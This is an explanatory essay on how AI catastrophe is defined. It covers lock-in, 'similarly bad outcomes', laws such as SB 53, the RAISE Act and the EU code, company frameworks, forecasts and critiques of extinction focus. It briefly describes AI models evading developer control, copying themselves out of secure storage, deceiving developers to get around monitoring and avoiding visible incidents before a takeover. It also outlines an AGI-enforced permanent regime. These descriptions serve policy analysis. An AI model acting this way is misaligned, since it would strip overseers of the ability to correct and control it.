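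*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) doubts that events would go this way. It objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and show a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. People's reactions to AI depend on how they interpret it, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. They may organize against it, and different countries may adopt it at different speeds. Jedlička expects that some of the greatest disruption could come from social conflict over AI that people expect but that has not yet arrived.

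Kulveit and colleagues think resistance would become harder as AI improved surveillance and replaced the police and soldiers who might have sided with protesters. This explains why late resistance might fail, but Jedlička's criticism applies best to the earlier period, when companies and governments still need people. His argument makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it would be just as bad if it happened.

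### Lock-in

A dictatorship would have to last to be about as bad as extinction, and no regime has lasted forever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

They say a feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterward. Extinction is therefore one kind of lock-in. Another is global value lock-in, after which powerful actors hold a much smaller range of values and are very unlikely to adopt others. The definition does not require change to be impossible. For example, a ruler who could change the constitution at any time, but never would, can still lock it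 in.

Forethought describes how a dominant world power could lock in a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or fills both with robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it restarts the original version to check that they still have the same goals.

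Such a regime would avoid the usual ways regimes end. Rulers die and their successors want something else, but an AI system need not age. Unlike soldiers and officials, who can join a coup, AI systems loyal to the regime would not. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its AI could prevent anyone else from building a rival force.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could preserve information about its values and that, once dominant, it could defend itself. They are less sure that anyone could give AI systems the intended values and keep them from drifting. But they warn that if people kept building more capable AI without solving that problem, the result might be permanent rule by misaligned AI instead of a return to normal. They conclude that a dominant institution could survive for at least millions of years, especially if it was willing to give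 up economic and technological progress. They claim this would be feasible but do not argue that anyone is likely to try it.

Lock-in weakens one argument for focusing on extinction, that only extinction is sure to have lasting effects. Forethought adds that human extinction may not end civilization for good. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, Forethought gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, it gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right and such civilizations would be about as good as ours, preventing extinction does perhaps a quarter as much for the long-term future as people might think.

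Lock-in is not always bad. People may want to protect human rights permanently, or to prevent anyone from ever locking in worse values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a stable institution could leave room for change through democratic votes or moral reflection. A target that ruled out all lock-in would exclude these safeguards too.

A permanent dictatorship might not look like one. Forethought expects that a regime with advanced technology could design its citizens, or at least its AI citizens, to support it, so it would not need to watch them. If they were also happy, this might not count as a catastrophe under a definition based only on well-being, but it probably would under one that included freedom.

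### "Similarly bad outcomes"

In September 2026, an Anthropic employee resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, then posted that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction, and what people were talking about.

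Benthall's question is partly about evidence. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Warnings that AI could kill everyone concern human life, but something else is exposed if AI could dominate humanity, and different experts have to assess that risk. A virologist can help judge whether a pathogen could kill everyone. To judge whether AI could dominate people, Benthall would look at the history of domination, who would pay to run the AI systems, and whether people could sabotage the systems' supplies of energy and parts.

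The formal definitions do address his point by counting an outcome as similarly bad if it destroys nearly as much expected value as extinction would. But people can still disagree about what "value" includes and how much is "nearly". Someone who does not want humans to become posthuman has no reason to regard one of Bostrom's crunches as a catastrophe. People also disagree about whether AI successors could be as valuable as humans, and whether comfortable people without power have lost most of what matters. Using extinction as the benchmark also assumes that extinction is itself enormously bad, which is false under some moral views. *Democratising Risk* criticizes abstract definitions in this field for hiding moral assumptions like these.

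The threshold also excludes some very large losses. An event that destroyed 40% of the future's value would not count as an existential catastrophe even at the lower of Greaves's two suggested values of α, although it might be far worse than anything in history. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many fall in between, even the wider target leaves out much of what matters.

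Supporters of the wider target can reply that a policy could prevent extinction and still allow these outcomes. Aiming only to prevent extinction could even help cause them. A world government with total surveillance might be very good at stopping anyone from building a weapon that could kill everyone, and officials who ranked policies only by their effect on extinction would count that in its favor. If they also wanted to prevent permanent dictatorship, they would have to weigh that danger against the risk of extinction.

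This is a good reason to care about more than extinction, but it does not require everyone to accept a general theory of value. Greaves notes that people can replace evaluative language with a description of the cases they consider most important. A government could list extinction, worldwide collapse without recovery, permanent dictatorship and permanent disempowerment as outcomes to prevent. Someone would still have to choose the list, and a few items would remain contested, because some people may see a dictatorship where others see a permanent safeguard. But people could debate each item separately and reject one while supporting the others.

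## The case for lower thresholds: counted deaths and damage

Lawmakers and AI companies mostly define catastrophe by numerical thresholds far below extinction. In California, 51 deaths or serious injuries can be enough. Applying such a definition requires people to count victims, add up damage and show what caused the harm, but not to estimate humanity's potential or judge which futures are worth having.

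### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's threshold comes from SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

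- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Some harms don't count however large they are. The law excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices is not property damage, so a cyberattack that cut a bank's market value by $5 billion and did no other harm would not qualify.

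SB 53's duties apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet both conditions. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own plan or misleads the public about the risks. The law does not forbid companies to release a dangerous model.

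The threshold of 50 people is partly an accident of drafting. It was 100 in an earlier version of California's bill, according to a State Assembly analysis, and the final law's findings do not explain the change. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment replaced the original definition of harm in New York's RAISE Act with California's. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

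Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also sets the threshold at 50 people. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits, although most of the law's duties don't start until 2028.

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The proposed FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but could give the government a stronger power to act on them. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Trahan wanted the bill to leave more protective state laws in place.

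### The European list

The European Union's code of practice lists kinds of risk rather than setting a minimum number of deaths. AI companies can voluntarily follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that do so must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

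The code's definition of loss of control covers the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if nobody dies. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which could undermine democracy without injuring anybody.

For each named risk, a company has to define measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. If the company then decides that the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale. This duty is stronger than any in SB 53, though the company sets its own standard.

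A company must tell the authorities within 10 days if its model contributes to even a single death. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of secure storage, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Thresholds inside companies

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than California. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers new risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not reach OpenAI's threshold.

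OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up entirely new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

OpenAI has changed its definition of catastrophic risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined it as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals", and included existential risk. The 2025 revision replaced "many individuals" with a specific number of people. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company also no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, which is one of the four risks the EU code requires companies to assess.

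OpenAI therefore works with more than one definition. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe. OpenAI acknowledges there that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently, but still calls the older one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 comes closest to using a worst-case target, because it starts with outcomes and works backward:

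1. Meta names catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as the spread of high-impact biological weapons.
2. It writes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome.
3. It identifies the abilities an attacker would need from an AI model.
4. It tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attacker to carry out a scenario.

Meta stops developing a model if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If the model would help substantially but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta can continue working on it but does not release it. The word "uniquely" narrows the first test considerably, because a model might make an attack much easier without being the only way to carry it out.

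Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, but its safety levels depend on what models can do. Anthropic separates models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons from those that could help make new kinds, and calls for stronger protections for the second group. Google DeepMind similarly uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped the subject from its own framework.

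| Law or framework | Deaths | Money | Required cause | Duty triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident: weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or evading control | Plan for the risk; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Plan for the risk; report incidents within 72 hours |
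| EU code | None for the four named risks; one death triggers a report | None | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks or manipulation | Don't proceed unless the risk is acceptable; report incidents |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | New risk from biological or chemical, cyber or AI self-improvement abilities | Safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level |
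| Meta, 2025 | None | None | Cyber, chemical or biological scenario that the model uniquely enables | Stop development |
| Anthropic | Thousands, as an example (2023) | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example (2023) | Abilities such as helping to make weapons | Stronger safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | Abilities such as assisting cyberattacks, weapons-making or manipulation | Review of safeguards before release |

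Companies have to decide what to do with a model before anybody is hurt, so they test what it can do. The death and damage thresholds describe the disasters those abilities might lead to, but no test measures how many people would die. Someone still has to judge whether a model that answers questions about viruses could contribute to 51 deaths or to 5,000.

### What counting makes possible

Courts can hear a case about a smaller catastrophe after it happens, which would be impossible after human extinction. Smaller catastrophes leave survivors and evidence, so a state attorney general can bring repair bills, medical records and computer logs to court, and judges have experience with disasters of this size. Judges would still have to decide whether the model "materially" contributed, and New York's law expressly lets a company argue that someone else was responsible, but these are ordinary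 legal disputes.

An insurer can price coverage for a chemical plant because other plants have had accidents and because the insurer expects to be around to pay claims. AI disasters have little history so far, which makes the first policies hard to price, but each disaster short of extinction would add to the record.

Low thresholds also make it possible to learn from incidents. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of reported incidents from 2027, and these can include near misses. For example, a developer may have to report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The state must also review each year whether its definitions of advanced models and their developers are out of date, but this review does not cover the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

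The low threshold has led to agreement on actual laws, which the 2023 statement on extinction did not. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported it too. People who think extinction from AI is impossible can vote for such a law because they only have to believe that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a chemical attack or a failed power grid.

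However, these laws require fairly little, which makes them easier to support. Industry groups objected to the Illinois audits. California's legislature passed an earlier, tougher bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Lowering the threshold from extinction to 50 deaths does not stop agreement from weakening as policies become more demanding.

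Supporters of worst-case targets also have a reason to support low thresholds, because preventing a small disaster may prevent a large one. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to release a pathogen works the same way whether the pathogen would have killed 60 people or 60 million, and the developer may not be able to tell these cases apart in advance.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its survey in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked for the probability that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

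Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Both dates are soon enough for people to check the forecasts and learn which forecasters to trust.

The panel considered only one higher death toll, a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts' median answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

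| AI-related event, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Not given | 62% | Not given |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50. Experts consider the smaller event at least 12 times as likely by 2050 as the larger one, even using the larger one's probability in the rapid scenario. Nearly every disaster in history, including both world wars, falls between the two thresholds, and the panel gives no estimate for an AI disaster that kills a million people. It also gives none for extinction in this survey, and a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

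Faster progress would also increase AI's share of the total risk of disasters on this scale. In the rapid scenario, the median expert sees a 15% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

The panel's 62% forecast covers a different set of events from California's legal definition of catastrophe. The panel's financial threshold is 100 times California's, so a cyberattack that did $2 billion in property damage could count under the law but not in the survey. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If an AI system miscalculated the load on a power grid and caused a blackout that killed hundreds, the event would probably fall outside California's definition,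 because the system would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. The law also excludes lawful military use by the federal government.

### Whether small and total disasters share causes

Some causes could produce disasters of almost any size. The early steps of a pathogen attack (getting expert help, making the agent and releasing it) are the same whether few or many people die, and the death toll depends partly on how easily the disease spreads. A model that has evaded its developer's control could likewise do a little damage or a great deal. Work to prevent small disasters from either cause therefore also helps prevent large ones.

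Better testing and backup systems would make a fatal blackout less likely but would do little to stop a pathogen or a war. If the forecasters are right that infrastructure errors are among the most likely causes of the first major AI disaster, governments could spend the following years fixing a problem that has little connection to extinction.

Large disasters might also happen without smaller ones first. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about automated drone fleets, the dangerous arrangement could work for years until one violation sets off a chain of attacks. An AI system capable of taking control from humans might avoid causing visible incidents beforehand, because they would alert people to the danger. A government that learned only from recorded deaths would have little reason to expect either event.

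The panel also disagreed about whether a warning would come first. Some forecasters expected smaller events to lead governments to impose protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. This is plausible if the danger grows slowly, but if it grows quickly, the rules might come too late. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that rapid AI progress leaves society less time to adapt.

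Relying on a single threshold also makes poor use of limited money, because every event above it counts the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an incident that kills 60 people from 4% to 2%, and another lowers the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. The first reduces the chance of an event that kills more than 50 people by 20 times as much as the second. But the first saves an average of 1.2 lives a year, while the second saves an average of about eight million. A company could avoid this mistake by setting several thresholds, which California's law allows but does not require.

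### Harms that a death count misses

Loss of control may not kill anyone at first. Suppose a model copies itself to servers outside its developer's reach and does nothing harmful for a year. Under SB 53, this could still be a catastrophic *risk*, because the definition covers foreseeable harm that has not yet happened. But loss of control counts as a reportable *incident* only if it causes death or bodily injury, or fits one of the law's other categories, such as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The EU code requires a report within five days if the copying amounts to a serious security breach, even if nobody is hurt.

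Requiring the damage to come from a single incident excludes harms that accumulate across many. The FBI reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about 21 times California's $1 billion threshold, but those losses came from a great many separate crimes. The panel's median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The extra $24 billion a year would be a serious cost of AI, even if no individual fraud approached $1 billion.

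Political harms are even harder to count. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert estimates a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen through surveillance and censorship, without any attack. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe under the broader definitions without causing any property damage.

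OpenAI's framework would not clearly cover such outcomes either. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria a risk must meet to be relevant to the framework: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Gradual disempowerment would be slow but could qualify as irreversible. It would be more likely to fail the measurability and severity criteria, because people could lose their influence over governments and companies while staying alive and growing richer.

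Lawmakers could deal with these gaps by naming specific outcomes alongside the numbers, as the EU code does with manipulation and loss of control, but they would lose some of the clarity that makes thresholds attractive. Investigators can establish whether 51 people died, but there is no equally simple test for whether a population has lost control of its future. The EU code lets each company define its own measurable risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could assess equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

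## The case against letting extreme outcomes set priorities

Supporters of these targets disagree about which disasters AI policy should aim to prevent, while critics doubt that extreme outcomes should set its priorities at all. Some critics object that a small group has defined the disasters for everyone else, and others argue that harms already happening deserve the attention instead.

### Who defines the catastrophe

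Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that an uncommon set of moral views, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has shaped the study of existential risk. It combines three views. Transhumanism places great value on people becoming "posthuman", for example by living far longer or becoming much more intelligent. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and so counts the creation of happy people as a gain. Strong longtermism holds that people should sometimes choose whatever is expected to be best for the very long run. Anyone who holds all three will regard failure to reach a vast, technologically advanced future as a catastrophe.

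Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe both include a permanent end to technological progress. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone, and they doubt that many people would agree. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of the 760 transhumanists who responded were men. Neither survey measures how much of the public would accept these ideas, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows.

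They also accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they worry about this one's influence. A vision-setting report from the UN secretary-general mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson referred to Toby Ord's work while Johnson was Britain's prime minister. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a related objection on behalf of poorer countries. It questions why wealthy people in the global North should frame extinction as the most important risk when misinformation, for example, has already done harm in Kenya.

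To avoid imposing anyone's values, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order cannot work, because people must know what their potential is before they can identify threats to it. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about virtue or equality might not see why.

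One proposal is to separate the study of extinction from its ethics. Scientists would investigate what could cause a global catastrophe or kill everyone. Why extinction would be bad, and which kinds of society are worth having, would be separate questions. Mixing them has already caused confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

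Aiming only to prevent human extinction avoids part of this criticism, because it requires no theory of posthuman value. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably agree that extinction should be avoided, and they suggest that some scholars might study only extinction.

But Cremer and Kemp also object to looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone, and a policy aimed only at preventing extinction can encourage this. To show that something could kill every human, a researcher has to imagine a complete chain of events. That is easier for a technology nobody has built than for climate change, where a great deal of data limits speculation. They would instead ask how much each danger raises the overall chance of extinction, including by weakening societies before something else strikes.

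### When the response is dangerous

Measures against one disaster can cause another. Cremer and Kemp call this "response risk", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already includes in its assessments. For example, governments might cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise very quickly.

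Fear can also help governments justify emergency powers, and few prospects are more frightening than extinction. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The threat of nuclear war led the country to build up unprecedented military secrecy and to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp conclude that these changes made the country less democratic but not necessarily safer.

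They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This does not prove that the provisions caused deaths, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly for reasons the study did not measure.

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom described one of the most extreme responses. He imagined a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers can send drones or police to stop a suspect. He argued that in some scenarios such a system would have to be running before anyone invented the dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats could use proposals like this to undermine democracy.

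These critics do not defend unrestricted AI development, and they ask why researchers so rarely consider stopping dangerous technologies. They point to a 1976 convention that seems to have curtailed research on military weather modification, and they suspect that bans would be simpler than trying to speed up safe technologies and slow down dangerous ones. But a worldwide ban on advanced AI would also carry response risk, because someone would have to inspect data centers and punish violators.

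Cremer and Kemp therefore want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Researchers could survey people about the futures they prefer, recruit colleagues with different values, and submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens for approval. Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups tend to make better judgments, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate disasters that could kill them. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures, including laws against ecocide.

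These are good reasons to ask the public, but a citizens' assembly might still make preventing extinction its main goal. A national assembly would also leave out foreigners and future generations, who would bear much of the risk.

### Present harms and limited attention

Governments can pass only so many laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that making extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, biased decisions, job losses and other harms that researchers have already documented. They compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could be catastrophic but is unlikely, so governments spend relatively little on preventing it.

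They also claim that work on present harms does more to reduce extreme risks than work on extreme risks does to reduce present harms. Teaching people to recognize manipulation by AI would protect them from today's scammers and might also help against a superintelligent system. By contrast, limits on open-source models, meant to keep AI under human control, could make the technology less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it.

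This claim is too strong, even by their own account. They want some research on extinction to continue, partly because work on detecting manipulative AI would have immediate benefits. If so, work on extreme risks can also reduce present harms. Their narrower claim, that extinction from AI should not rank alongside nuclear war and pandemics, depends mainly on how likely such an extinction is.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a similar argument based on timing. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems, but said they would eventually have to deal with existential risk if companies wanted to build superintelligence. It argued that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing research even at the level of a human technician. AI has since advanced far beyond the systems it described, which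 makes the case for waiting much weaker, though the case for acting on present harms does not depend on slow progress.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that preventing extinction is not a neutral goal, even though its near-universal support makes it attractive. They say that choosing it draws attention away from harms that are harder to count and from disputes such as how much power AI companies should have. It also suits those companies, which can present themselves as responsible by funding research on future dangers while avoiding accountability for their current products.

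Some critics of focusing on extreme outcomes would start from human rights, which they think governments may not trade away for benefits elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch, for example, develops ways to assess how AI affects fundamental rights, and investigates discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. It also tested safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland and found that they did not reliably recognize regional candidates.

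Müller and Spielkamp add that neglecting rights could itself lead to disaster. Rights violations can weaken democracy, which makes it harder for societies to cooperate against existential threats. They consider this path about as plausible as a collapse caused by misaligned AI. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to protect democratic institutions.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

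Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, lets companies steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on the future too. These effects then supposedly draw attention away from present harms.

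The authors find little evidence for most of this. For example, the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The authors accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to control a superintelligent system. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause.

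The California example shows that lawmakers can act on present harms while others warn about extinction, but not what they would have done without those warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

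In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of the existential-risk headlines.

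| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42, narrowly not significant | +0.11, not significant |

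The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The 0.42-point drop in May fits the distraction argument best, but it just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

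Five headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without giving anything up, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on deepfakes. The experiments did not measure the critics' main concerns, which are legislators' time, research grants and agency budgets. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by a supporter of work on existential risk, therefore goes too far when it treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

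A better test of institutions would compare committee hours, grants and staffing before and after extinction became a prominent subject. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT, which was released at about the same time.

Campaigners who want to prevent extinction might gain more support by talking first about present harms. According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, while concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

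### What "AI safety" should mean

The word "safety" can influence who gets funding and which experts governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject the narrower view that the field is mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems.

One argument against letting extreme outcomes set priorities is that small and large harms often have the same source. A language model can produce hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both were in its training data. Most technical safety research also uses existing models, and its methods often apply to both kinds of harm. If "AI safety" meant only preventing catastrophes, two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team that connected its results to future catastrophes would be doing AI safety.

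Critics also think a field focused narrowly on extreme outcomes would prevent less harm. It would automatically give low priority to work on bias or privacy, and governments might leave experts on those subjects out of discussions about safety. Companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

One objection is that a broader field might neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it would not do so. But setting priorities by harm reduction requires comparing harms. Someone who multiplies the number of possible deaths by their probability may still put extinction first, while someone who distrusts the probabilities has no obvious way to rank extinction risk.

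The field can also be defined broadly while policy has a narrow target. Medicine covers every disease, but a health ministry can still concentrate on one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case against reserving the word "safety" for extreme risks, but their argument does not establish which risks governments should address first.

### Preparing for many outcomes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favor preparing society for many possible shocks instead of organizing policy around one. They argue that governments that fear superintelligence will want to keep powerful AI in a few hands and control it closely. But if the main danger comes from people who use AI for terrorism, repression or exploitation, concentrating the technology could make that danger worse. They do not expect experts to settle which view is right, and they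 doubt that a compromise would work, because the two views call for opposing policies.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They propose four groups of policies:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the knowledge and skills that good policy needs, for example through technical expertise in government and transparency from AI developers
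- setting up direct defenses, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open models and multiple regulators

They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens. Spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would do it cautiously and be ready to change course.

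A resilience strategy places much of the defense outside the AI model. A model has no information about whether the persuasive email it writes is for a marketer or a scammer, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on email filters and secure browsers. To defend against biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. These defenses work whether or not the attacker uses AI. If a government relies mainly on keeping models scarce, one theft or leak could defeat its whole strategy.

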